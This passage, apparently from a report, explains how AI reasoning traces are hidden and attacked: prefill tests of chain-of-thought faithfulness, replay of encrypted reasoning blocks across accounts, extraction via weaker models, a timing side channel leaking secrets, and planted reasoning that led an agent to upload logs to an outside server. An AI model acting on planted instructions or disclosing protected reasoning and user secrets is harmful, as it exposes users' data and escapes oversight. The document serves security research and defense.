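2. Change 68 to 78, delete everything after it, and have the model continue from there.
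3. Compare the answers. If the model now says 418 instead of 408, it was relying on the line that changed.
4. If it still says 408 without mentioning the error, it either worked out the answer some other way or silently corrected the mistake. In both cases, the written steps don't fully account for the answer.

Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic introduced tests like this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes, paraphrased the text and replaced it with filler.

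Before the February 2026 change, researchers could turn off extended thinking, ask Claude to reason step by step in its visible reply, and then prefill an altered version of those steps. They can't do this on Claude 4.6 and later models. The change didn't affect editing of Claude's hidden reasoning, because Anthropic had never allowed prefill while extended thinking was on.

Researchers can still paste the altered steps into a user message and ask Claude to continue from there, much as Anthropic recommends for interrupted replies. This is a poor substitute because Claude would be reading someone else's work, and it might check a user's arithmetic more carefully than its own. If Claude caught the error, the researcher wouldn't know whether it would have caught the same error in its own reasoning.

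Anthropic could ease this problem by giving approved researchers the access its auditor already has. It already offers something related for old models. When it retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, it said researchers could ask to keep using the model through its External Researcher Access Program. Opus 4.1 predates the ban, so it presumably still accepts prefills. But it is several generations old, and a finding about its visible reasoning might not apply to a model like Fable 5.2, which always reasons in private.

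### Where prefill still works

Anthropic still accepts prefills for Claude models older than 4.6. Its API documentation covers Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which can take a prefill as long as their reasoning is off. This leaves a known route for misuse open on these models, but removing it would break programs that customers have already built on them, and the older models are less capable tools for misuse than the newer ones.

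Prefill is also available for many open-weight models. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis write that vLLM, a widely used program for running these models, and several model-hosting companies support it. They recommend that providers of closed models either screen or block text that users put in the assistant's messages. Screening would have let Anthropic keep harmless uses such as an opening bracket, but Anthropic would have had to judge which openings were harmless, and the results on Qwen show how much difference a little punctuation can make.

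## Encrypted reasoning blocks and how researchers read them

Anthropic could ban prefill by rejecting any request that contained one, but it can't ban returned reasoning, because a model in the middle of a tool-use task needs its earlier trace back. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore encrypt the trace before they send it to the customer. Until the summer of 2026, their servers decrypted a block even if it came from a different conversation or customer, and researchers used this to read traces the companies meant to keep private.

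### What the encryption protects

Ordinary encryption turns a text into characters that only the holder of a secret key can turn back. Authenticated encryption adds a way to detect changes. For a reasoning trace, it works roughly like this:

1. The provider's server encrypts the trace with its key and a nonce, a number that it uses only once. The result is the ciphertext.
2. The server computes a short code called a tag: tag = MAC(key, nonce, context, ciphertext). MAC stands for message authentication code, and nobody can compute a valid one without the key.
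3. The user's program stores the nonce, ciphertext and tag together as one block, and later sends the block back.
4. The server computes the tag again. If the result matches the tag in the block, it decrypts the trace and gives it to the model. If not, it rejects the block.

Users can't read the block, and if they change even one character of the ciphertext, they can't produce the new tag to match. They can still copy the block and send it anywhere. A valid tag proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block belongs in the conversation where it appears.

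The "context" in the formula can supply that proof. It consists of facts the server already knows about the request, such as which account sent it. Suppose an accountant asks a strong model to find an error in a client's payroll, and the model mentions the client's bank details in its reasoning. When the server computes the tag, it could include the accountant's account, the model's name and a fingerprint of the conversation so far. When the block comes back, the server takes the values for those three items from the new request.

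| What is different when the block comes back | If the tag covers only the block | If the tag also covers the context |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The server decrypts it | The server decrypts it |
| One character of the ciphertext | The server rejects it | The server rejects it |
| The account | A stranger's model session can read the accountant's trace | The server rejects it |
| The model | A cheaper model reads the trace and may repeat it | The server rejects it |
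| The earlier messages | The model takes the trace for its own reasoning about some other request | The server rejects it |

The failures in the last three rows of the middle column all occurred in 2026 tests. Panfilov and colleagues report that no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption as of July that year, so outsiders had to work out the design by experiment.

### Green's tests

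The cryptographer Matthew Green came across encrypted reasoning blocks when he was setting up an AI agent and got an error message about a "signature" in Claude's thinking. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026) describes his weekend of experiments that followed. He found that the field contained what looked like authenticated ciphertext rather than a digital signature, and that it got longer when the model did more reasoning.

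The API returned an error whenever Green altered the encrypted part of a block, but it accepted old blocks he sent back unaltered, whether later in the same conversation, in a new one, or on a different account. This was true of both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI also accepted blocks from its other models, while Anthropic did so less readily. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers. If so, this is worst for customers who care about privacy, since even a company that had asked OpenAI to store none of its data would be relying on the same key as everyone else.

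A server can accept a block without the model using it, and most of the blocks Green replayed had no visible effect. But in one test, GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and Green sent the encrypted block to a new session on another account. The reply contained the same number, although no message in the new session had included it.

Green got no further than that. If he had told the model in the first session not to reveal the information, it mostly withheld it in the second session too. He suspected that some wording would get the models to reveal what they were withholding, but he couldn't find one, and he wrote the post partly so that someone else would try.

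### A secret that leaks through length

Green also found that, without decrypting anything, a user can tell roughly how much a model has reasoned from the size of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens on the bill, or the time the model takes to reply.

Green put a secret in a model's instructions and told the model never to reveal it. He then asked for a calculation that was short if a particular binary digit of the secret was 0 and very long if it was 1. The model could do this without disobeying because its visible reply was the same in both cases, but the length of its reasoning revealed the digit. Green ran 80 trials on a secret of eight binary digits, ten for each digit, and found that response times carried a very similar signal to block sizes. An attacker could therefore use the method through an ordinary chat window, with no access to the blocks.

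The method is slow. Eight binary digits encode about one character, so at ten trials per digit, a 20-character password would take 1,600 requests. Green also failed to extract the secrets he most wanted, the companies' hidden instructions to their models. He found that GPT and Claude have no such instructions when a developer uses them through the API, but will produce made-up ones if pressed.

Better encryption wouldn't fix this leak, because the attacker never opens the block. A provider could pad every block to a standard size, but the bill and the waiting time would still depend on how much the model reasoned. Green's best suggestion was for models to apply a policy check before they reason about a secret, though he noted that such a check often requires reasoning. A developer can avoid the risk more simply by not putting secrets in the instructions of a model that strangers can talk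 to.

Green reported both findings to the companies. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in replayed blocks or in the length of reasoning, but might warn developers in its documentation. Green thought this reasonable, but still urged both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions and accounts. He couldn't say exactly what might go wrong, but thought the companies should fix the weaknesses before anything did.

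### Why a weaker model could disclose a stronger one's trace

Within about two months, Panfilov and colleagues found out what could go wrong by giving a block to the weakest of the same company's models that could read it. Green had instead tried to persuade capable models to repeat a block's contents.

The attack depended on two fairly sensible decisions. First, the companies had put most of their effort into protecting the reasoning of their best models, which they train to refuse requests to disclose it, with filters on inputs and outputs as a second layer. Their cheaper models had weaker protections, which is understandable, since those models' own reasoning is less worth stealing. Second, the companies had made reasoning blocks portable between models, so that a customer could switch to a cheaper model partway through a task without losing the reasoning so far. As a result, the server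 would decrypt a strong model's reasoning and give it to a weaker model, and an attacker could then prompt the weaker model to copy it out.

The researchers did not break the encryption. They also never asked the strong model to reveal anything, so a company watching for suspicious requests to that model would have seen none.

| Company | Model that copied out the traces | Traces it could read in July 2026 |
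|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Those of all the other Claude models tested except Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | Those of the GPT-5.6 family and earlier models |
| Google | Gemini Robotics 1.6 | Those of the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series |

Anthropic had evidently already stopped its weaker models from reading the traces of Fable 5, its newest model, so it had a defense against this attack but had not applied it to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5.

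Of the weak models, Haiku 4.5 needed only a single fixed prompt for all the programming problems described below, while GPT-5.6 Luna needed repeated attempts and different prompts for different blocks. Even so, the secrecy of every trace in a family depended on the least protected model that could read it.

### How accurate the recovered traces were

The researchers had no original traces to check against, so they compared the number of tokens they recovered with the number billed, as described in the section on summaries. They calculated the ratio of recovered to billed tokens for each of 17 models on 120 programming problems. If the bill listed 6,000 reasoning tokens and the recovered text came to 5,900, the ratio would be 0.98.

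Panfilov and colleagues report in a summary for the security company Snyk that the median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and that between 82% and 89% of the traces came within 5% of their original length. A model that was summarizing or making up plausible reasoning would be very unlikely to match the original length so often.

But the check can't detect a wrong word or number, because changing 60 to 90 doesn't change a trace's length. It is also weaker for OpenAI and Google, whose traces the researchers selected partly by length. The researchers stopped each transcription at 12,000 tokens, so the longest traces were cut short. Between 11% and 18% of the traces did not meet the 5% threshold.

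The researchers' work on private data gives better evidence that the details are right. In sessions that real users had published, they recovered 704 private items from encrypted blocks, and 640 of these also appeared in the readable part of the same session. A model that was inventing text could not have guessed somebody's password. The matches therefore suggest that the weak models were copying text rather than inventing it, though they don't prove that every sentence is exact.

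### Private data in published sessions

People who build or study AI agents often publish complete records of their sessions so that others can check or repeat the work. The records include the encrypted blocks, which look like harmless strings of random characters. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded the 315,320 blocks in them. They then used a language model to flag private information.

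Only 1,028 blocks (0.3%) contained secrets or personal data, but sessions averaged 47 blocks each, and 328 sessions (4.9%) had at least one leak. Some of the personal data was fictional, because certain benchmarks give the model an invented person with a passport number and a payment card for its tasks, so the researchers counted real users' sessions separately. Those sessions contained 62 API keys (codes that let a program use a paid service), 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and 7 private keys, along with 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them.

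Confidential details often ended up in the reasoning because a user had asked the agent to remove them before publication. The agent reread the conversation and listed in its reasoning what it had to remove. In one published session, a version of GPT-5.2 repeated the API keys it was supposed to delete from the project. The keys would then have remained in the encrypted reasoning even after they were deleted from the project.

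These numbers don't clearly show how much harm the flaw did. Of the 704 items from real users' sessions, 91% were also in the readable text, where anyone could find them without decoding anything. The other 64 appeared only in the encrypted blocks. They may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, or users may have deleted them from the visible text before sharing it. So in this sample, the main problem was that people published their passwords in readable text, and the encrypted blocks made it somewhat worse.

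The 64 cases still matter despite their small number, because they may include users who had been careful. A user who wants to share a session can search the readable text for passwords but cannot search the blocks, so the only safe option is to delete all the blocks. Panfilov and colleagues also expect private records to contain many more secrets than public ones, which seems likely, since people tend to publish sessions they consider harmless. They advise anyone who has shared blocks from a session involving secrets to treat those secrets as stolen.

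### Harmful text and planted instructions

In the car example from the section on summaries, Claude Opus 4.8's answer was harmless but its decoded reasoning was less so. Encryption was supposed to keep such material from the user, and a filter that checks only the answer would miss it.

Panfilov and colleagues accept that this is a point in favor of encryption. But their only evidence for the danger is one example, which is mild because the weaknesses of those cars were already well known. They did not measure how often a model refuses in its answer but provides seriously dangerous help in its reasoning. Some open-weight models did this in the prefill tests, but in those tests an attacker had written the start of their reasoning.

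Encryption can also hide an attack from the user. An attacker can't write an encrypted block directly, but can get a model to reason about an instruction and save the resulting block. If someone else later loads that block into their session, the model treats the instruction as its own conclusion. This makes the instruction more dangerous than one on a web page, which a well-trained model has some reason to distrust. Neither the user nor a monitor that reads the visible conversation can see it.

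In the PowerPoint example from the section on summaries, the planted reasoning came from o4-mini, an older and smaller model than GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted on it. Panfilov and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, based on the fact that long agent runs are expensive and a researcher may prefer to continue one that somebody else has published. They took a long published session from PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can train other models, and inserted a reasoning block near the end. Opus 4.7 continued the work, kept a log of its research methods as the planted instruction required, and uploaded the log to an outside server after every change.

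Both were demonstrations without a measured success rate, and the attack works only if the victim loads a stranger's blocks. Green had also thought that if a company builds a chatbot on one of these APIs and doesn't check what its users send, a user might be able to insert a block from elsewhere into the conversation.

Panfilov and colleagues told the three companies, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, about their attacks before publishing in August 2026. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and by publication the researchers found that they could no longer repeat any of the attacks. About three months earlier, in May, Anthropic had told Green that replayed blocks had no security implications.

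### The repairs

All three companies now tie blocks to their context, though they differ in how strictly they do it and for which models.

| What has to match | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | For all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and for new accounts on several other models | From GPT-6.2 on | Yes |
| Account | For blocks from four recent models | Organization and, from GPT-6.2 on, the end user | Google Cloud project |
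| Model | Only certain other models can read a block | Same family, and not a less capable model | Same family and class |
| If the conversation doesn't match | Error, unless the developer chooses to drop the block | The API drops the block | The service drops the block |

Anthropic calls its check on the earlier conversation "preserved thinking". In some cases the check covers only new accounts, meaning those created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with these accounts because they have the highest concentration of distillation-related abuse. Its stated reason for the check is that, by editing the conversation before a block, "a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning". The next section discusses whether the check does much to stop rivals from training on Claude's traces.

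Anthropic gives privacy as one reason for its separate account check. A block from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 works only in the account that produced it or a linked account, so a stranger who finds a published session can't have its blocks decoded. For Opus 5.5 and several other models, Anthropic says only that it may leave out blocks from another account if that account is no longer in good standing.

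Anthropic's rules mostly allow reasoning to move up from one model to another, but not down. Fable 5.1 can read a block from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read one from Fable 5.1. OpenAI does the same within each family of models. These restrictions target the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues found. OpenAI's check on the end user may also help with the chatbot problem that Green described, if the company running the chatbot gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each user.

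In July, Panfilov and colleagues found that every Gemini model they tested could read the thoughts of every other. Google's documentation shows its changes since then. In the current Korean edition of its guide, Google Cloud tells developers to return each block within the same conversation, model and project. A small Flash-Lite model can't process thoughts from Flash or Pro, and older model families can't process thoughts from newer ones.

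The older blocks are harder to deal with. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that providers retire the keys they used before the repairs, which would make every block already on the internet permanently unreadable. Customers could then no longer resume old sessions, so the researchers suggest a transition period in which providers reissue blocks to customers who can prove that a session was theirs. There is no sign that the companies have retired the old keys. Google says its blocks never expire, and Anthropic says every current Claude model can still read blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models.

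Haiku 4.5 is still listed as able to read Opus 4.8's blocks, and the researchers used that combination. Since their attack no longer works, something other than the published compatibility rules must be stopping it, possibly the improved classifiers for detecting distillation that Anthropic mentions. A classifier is a weaker guarantee than checking the tag against the account, because a classifier can miss an attack, while the tag check rejects every block from another account.

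### What the repairs cost developers

Many legitimate programs edit a conversation while it is in progress. The most common reason is probably compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the conversation still fits in the model's context window. Other programs insert reminders into earlier messages, or add and remove tools.

A coding agent might go through 60 rounds of tool calls, after which its developer's program replaces the first 40 with a one-page summary and leaves the last 20 unchanged. Under preserved thinking, every reasoning block in those 20 rounds now fails because the text before it has changed. The developer gets an error unless they choose to let the API drop the blocks, in which case Claude continues without the reasoning behind its last 20 steps and may have to redo some of it. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can significantly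 increase output tokens and recommends it only as a stopgap.

Anthropic offers replacements, as it did for prefill. Its compaction feature can summarize the older rounds and keep the recent ones word for word, and another feature lets developers change tools without editing earlier messages. Both are still in beta. Developers who use Anthropic's compaction let it decide what an agent remembers, which many will want to decide themselves because it has a large effect on how well the agent works. Using these features may save developers money, because the API can reuse more of its earlier computation when a conversation hasn't changed.

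Removing a secret has also become harder. If a user pastes a password into the fifth message of a conversation and the developer later deletes it, Anthropic tells the developer to delete every reasoning block after that message too. This is good advice in any case, because Claude may have repeated the password in any of those blocks. The published sessions show that secrets can remain in the reasoning when people clean only the text they can read.

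OpenAI's rule is less strict. A developer can delete whole items from the history without losing the reasoning that follows, as long as the remaining items are unchanged. OpenAI and Anthropic both report which blocks they have dropped. Without these reports, a developer might notice only that the agent seems more forgetful, because a model still replies after losing its reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues foresaw most of these problems and proposed a looser check. The context for each new block would depend on the user, the session and the block before it:

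context for block *n* + 1 = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(reasoning in block *n* ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. Block 7 is then valid only in the same user's session and only after block 6. The server would also keep a small fingerprint of the session, so it could still confirm the order of the remaining blocks after a developer removed some. Developers could shorten a conversation, split it into two branches or move to a cheaper model without losing all the reasoning.

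The researchers acknowledge that this wouldn't stop an attacker who replays a whole conversation in order. It would only make the attack more laborious, because copying a single block would no longer be enough. The formula covers the model's earlier reasoning but not the text of the user's messages, so it might not prevent the edits that most worry Anthropic. Anthropic's stricter rule probably protects better against customers who want to extract traces, but the looser one causes less trouble for other customers.

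### Can a trace be hidden from a user who can question the model?

Panfilov and colleagues argue that no encryption scheme can fully solve the problem, because the model the user is talking to has to receive the earlier reasoning in readable form to use it. Unless that model can resist every attempt to make it repeat what it has read, the reasoning is at most "semi-hidden".

This is true of the repaired systems. An account owner can continue a genuine conversation with Opus 5.5, with every block in its proper place, and ask the model what it was thinking. The tags will all be valid, so only the model's training and the provider's filters can prevent it from answering. Newer Claude models may refuse such a request under a category that Anthropic calls "reasoning extraction".

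But the argument applies mainly to the customer who generated the trace, who is also the person the companies want to keep from copying it. If the server checks the account, a stranger who finds a published block can't have a model read it, so the block is hidden about as well as encryption can hide anything. Encryption can therefore protect users' secrets from other people quite well, but it protects the companies' secrets from their own customers only to the extent that the model doesn't reveal them.

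"Semi-hidden" reasoning also varies widely in how hard it is to recover. In July an attacker could recover traces from Opus 4.8 with one fixed prompt to a cheap model. The same attacker now has to get past the strong model itself, on an account that the provider can close. The protection has improved, though it will never be complete.

A provider could also keep the trace on its own servers and give the customer only an identifier. OpenAI already does this by default, saving each response for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. Panfilov and colleagues write that this approach would rule out replay and extraction altogether. That is true for a published session, which would contain no encrypted text to decode, but it seems too strong for the customer's own conversations, because the model still reads the stored trace and the customer can still ask about it. The server would also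 have to check who is using an identifier and with which model, or it would recreate the old flaw.

Storing traces on the provider's servers creates its own privacy problem. A hospital or law firm may reasonably prefer to store an unreadable block itself rather than have the provider store a readable trace. Storing every trace would also raise the provider's costs and complicate its API.

The simplest alternative is to delete the trace once the model has answered. Alibaba's newer Qwen models have a setting for this, and until recently deletion was close to normal practice at other providers. Anthropic removes the reasoning from earlier turns for its older models, including Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 ignored earlier reasoning by default. Once a trace is deleted, it can't leak from a published session or carry an instruction into another person's session, and no one can extract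 it later by questioning the model.

Deletion doesn't work in the middle of a task, because the model needs its reasoning from one tool call to the next. For an agent that works for hours on a single request, this rules out deleting nearly all of the reasoning. The companies have also been moving toward keeping more reasoning, and recent Claude and GPT models keep it from every earlier turn by default. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 5% better on one benchmark when it kept its reasoning, which gives some idea of how much deletion might hurt an agent's performance. The loss would probably be small in ordinary conversations about private matters, where each question stands more or less on its own, and developers can already leave the old blocks out.

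## Whether hiding reasoning stops rivals from copying a model

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their own models on Claude's outputs. It said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Six months after publishing these accusations, Anthropic began checking returned reasoning blocks to stop distillation.

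| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic reported about reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | It asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | In a later phase, it tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nothing specific; it targeted coding and the use of tools |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, so most of the alleged copying may have had little to do with hidden reasoning. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic can't prevent that by hiding Claude's reasoning, because the grade is part of the visible reply.

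Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It didn't publish those records or include any response from the accused, so readers have to trust its attribution. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, described the accusation as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice. Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate when a company makes smaller versions of its own models, but the use of fake accounts is much harder to defend.

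OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Reuters' *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees were finding ways around its access restrictions. According to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. Just Security says the memo corroborates Anthropic's account, which it does to some extent, though OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

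Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini output its full reasoning instead of a summary. Google inferred from the range of questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It didn't name them, but said that such attacks come from researchers and private companies around the world. Google says it recognized the campaign in real time and "lowered the risk", which leaves open whether the attackers obtained any of the reasoning.

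All three companies were already hiding the raw reasoning of their current models, and rivals still tried to copy them. But the amount of effort rivals put into extracting reasoning traces suggests that the traces were more useful to them than answers alone.

### What a trace adds to an answer

A student model learns from a teacher by predicting the teacher's text one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

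loss = −Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens)

Suppose the question is how many zeros are at the end of 100!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The answer is 24. A student model trained only on the question and answer learns to output 24, which doesn't help it answer the same question for 200!.

In its trace, the teacher might first state that each zero needs a factor of 2 and a factor of 5, and that there are plenty of 2s. It might then count 20 multiples of 5, four of which contain a second 5, and add 20 and 4. The student gets feedback on each step, and most steps are easy to predict from the one before. If it learns the method, it can work out that 200! ends in 40 + 8 + 1 = 49 zeros. Panfilov and colleagues describe a trace as a much denser training signal than a final response.

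The benefit of training on traces can also grow after the first round. The think tank CNAS (2026) explains that a model trained on good examples can solve more of the problems it gets in reinforcement learning, so it learns from harder ones. Developers can then use what it has learned to train a better base model. A small benchmark gain may therefore understate the value of traces to a company that keeps training.

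### Rebuilding traces from answers and summaries

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, tested whether a rival could make its own traces from the text that companies still show. They collected traces from a DeepSeek model that displays them and had another model summarize them in the style of OpenAI's summaries. They then trained an "inversion model" to generate a full trace from a question, answer and summary.

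Next, they sent 10,000 questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, for about $173, and had the inversion model write a trace for each reply. The invented traces had to be useful for training, but they didn't have to match OpenAI's real ones. OpenAI's visible answers helped a lot with this. In an example about vectors, the summary only lists the steps, but the answer contains all the algebra.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues trained small open-weight student models on the results. The table shows how one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics. The "weak model" is a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters.

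| Training material for the student | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Traces rebuilt with an inversion model based on R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |
| The weak model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Traces rebuilt with an inversion model based on the weak model | 73.2% | 31.6% |

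Training on rebuilt traces raised the student model's score on MATH500 by 4.8 percentage points, from 71.2% to 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues emphasize a larger difference of 7.6 points, which compares the student trained on rebuilt traces with one trained on answers alone. Training on answers alone had lowered the student's score to 68.4%.

Some of that gain came from R1. It is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, and training on its own traces improved the student just as much on JEEBench. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 59.6% on MATH500 after training on R1's traces and 52.4% after training on the rebuilt ones. A company with free access to R1 would therefore have had little reason to copy GPT-5.4 mini.

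The results with the weak model are more relevant to a company trying to catch up with a leader, because the inversion model was trained only on traces from a much worse model than the one being copied. Training on the rebuilt traces still raised the student's score by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, but its score on a programming benchmark fell from 28.9% to 25.6%. The gains and the experiment were both small. With the R1-based inversion model, the MATH500 score reached 80.8% when the researchers used 15,000 questions, whereas Anthropic's report describes campaigns with millions of exchanges.

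Zhang and colleagues also copied R1 itself, which let them compare rebuilt traces with real ones. On JEEBench, R1's real traces raised the Qwen student's score by 15.4 points. Traces that the weak inversion model rebuilt from answers and summaries raised it by 8.0 points, and traces it rebuilt from answers alone raised it by only 1.4. In this test, hiding the trace removed about half the benefit of copying, and hiding the summary as well removed nearly all of it. MATH500 is less informative, since even the real traces added only one point.

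This gives some support to Anthropic's decision to return an empty reasoning field by default, but a customer who wants to copy Claude can turn the summaries back on.

### Getting a model to display its reasoning

In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), Lu, Tsai and colleagues tried to get the hidden reasoning from the model itself. Their prompts included examples with the reasoning in the visible reply, in a code-like format, and the model often followed the pattern. They used only open-weight models and simulated hiding the reasoning, which respected commercial providers' terms and let them compare the displayed reasoning with the real trace.

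They report that students trained with these elicited traces scored 2.09 times as high as with answers alone, 1.25 times as high as with summaries, and 96.7% as high as with real traces. Each ratio compares average test scores, which include what the student could do before training. The table shows approximate averages over five benchmarks and two teacher models, calculated from the published scores.

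| Training material for the student | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0 |
| Answers alone | 15.0 |
| Summaries | 25.6 |
| Traces rebuilt by the method of Zhang and colleagues | 25.9 |
| Elicited traces | 31.5 |
| Real traces | 32.6 |

The 2.09 mostly reflects how much training on the answers hurt the student. Its MATH500 score fell from 71% to about 25%, perhaps because it had learned to answer without working through the problem. Elicited traces raised the untrained student's score by about 5.5 points, and real traces raised it by about 6.6. Elicited traces gave roughly five-sixths of the benefit of real ones, less than 96.7% but still a serious leak.

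Neither summaries nor rebuilt traces improved the average. This is a reason to doubt that the rebuilding method works reliably, though Lu and colleagues ran it as a competitor to their own method, so the test wasn't a neutral replication. They also chose the best version of each student by its scores on the same benchmarks, which probably slightly inflates the results for every kind of training.

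Some models revealed much less of their reasoning than others. Lu and colleagues scored the overlap between the displayed reasoning and the model's normal trace on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.355 and Qwen3-14B 0.322, but the newer Qwen3.6-27B scored only 0.158, about what Qwen3-14B scored when the researchers simply asked it to repeat its reasoning. The results can't show how much Claude, GPT or Gemini would reveal, since their developers add other protections.

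### Claude's style in Kimi K3

A model that had learned from Claude's reasoning might respond to it unusually. Panfilov and colleagues tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for this, using traces from Claude Opus 4.8 that they had recovered from encrypted blocks. They began K3's reasoning on each of 30 difficult exam questions with the first 1% of Claude's trace, sometimes only four or five tokens. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer.

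The researchers measured how many words and short phrases from the opening of Claude's answer also appeared in K3's. The overlap rose on 29 of the 30 questions. On science and mathematics questions, the average rose from 0.160 to 0.305. In one geometry problem, Claude's trace began with a statement that this was a known problem, and the first four tokens of that sentence alone raised the overlap from 0.18 to 0.80. These figures use the closest match in batches of up to 100 answers, so a typical answer was less similar.

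K3 doesn't seem to adopt just any style it is given. Its answers changed little when the opening came from Inkling, another open-weight model, and Inkling's answers changed little when the opening came from Claude. K3 and GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, also predicted the recovered Claude and GPT text much better than Inkling or DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

All this fits Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot, but Panfilov and colleagues say it can't establish distillation. K3 could have learned Claude's habits from public text, since many people have published their Claude sessions and any customer could once read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning. The sample was also small, the recovered traces may contain errors, and the researchers didn't control the services that ran the models. Even proof that K3 learned Claude's style wouldn't show that it learned its mathematics from Claude. The best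 test would be to retrain K3 without any text from Claude, which only Moonshot could do.

### Refusing, watching accounts and altering traces

Newer Claude models may refuse requests to reveal their reasoning. Some evidence suggests that training a model to resist such requests works better than filtering or rewording its prompts. In tests by Lu and colleagues, two prompt-level defenses made little difference, but retraining Qwen3-14B to resist cut the share of replies containing reasoning in a usable format from 78.2% to 50.0%.

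However, a model cannot easily refuse requests that also have ordinary uses. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to explain how someone might have arrived at a finished answer. A mathematics teacher might ask for the same thing, so a model that refused would be much less useful. Such a request is suspicious only when thousands of similar ones arrive together.

Providers look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such prompt looks harmless, but variations sent tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest an attempt to copy the model. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect this, shares technical indicators with other AI companies, and checks educational, research and startup accounts more carefully. It says its account check on reasoning blocks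 makes it harder for distillers to move collected transcripts to a new account after a ban.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that preventing distillation is ultimately a technical question. Semafor reports that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to find customers who score its models' responses, try to extract reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Such monitoring can catch copying that doesn't involve reasoning traces, such as using Claude as a grader. But honest researchers testing a model also send thousands of similar prompts and score the responses. Anthropic doesn't say in its report how often its classifiers flag these researchers.

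Honest customers can complain about a defense if they know it has affected them. A passage from Anthropic about Claude Fable 5, quoted by Willison (2026), implies that users can see when the company intervenes against a suspected distillation attempt. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its defenses "can degrade student model performance", but doesn't explain how, or say whether Google would tell the customer.

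One way to spoil a student's training is to alter the traces it learns from. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) does this by deleting sentences that heavily influence the rest of the reasoning. It finds them by measuring how strongly later sentences attend to them, and starts with those that express doubt, make a plan or check earlier work. In the trace about 100!, it might delete the decision to count only the 5s and leave the sum of 20 and 4.

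Students learned less from the edited traces, and the effect grew as the researchers deleted more sentences. The teacher's accuracy on the MATH benchmark stayed at 54.7% because the deletions came after it had answered. An earlier defense, which changes the teacher's choice of words as it writes, cut the teacher's accuracy to 40.2% at the strongest setting. Hartman and colleagues tested only fairly small models, with students of one to three billion parameters, so the method might work differently on the models companies want to protect.

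This protection would also make the traces worse for honest readers. On MATH, a model rated the original traces 4.62 for coherence, fluency and completeness. The rating fell to 4.34 when the researchers deleted up to five sentences, and to 2.56 when they deleted up to 30. On easier school problems, the heaviest editing lowered the rating from 4.89 to 1.06.

The rating probably understates the harm, because the method deletes the same expressions of doubt that summaries tend to drop, but without notice. People know when they are reading a summary, whereas a researcher studying an edited trace may blame the model for leaving out something the provider deleted. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a copier can ignore an edited trace and rebuild one from the answer.

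### Safety and competition

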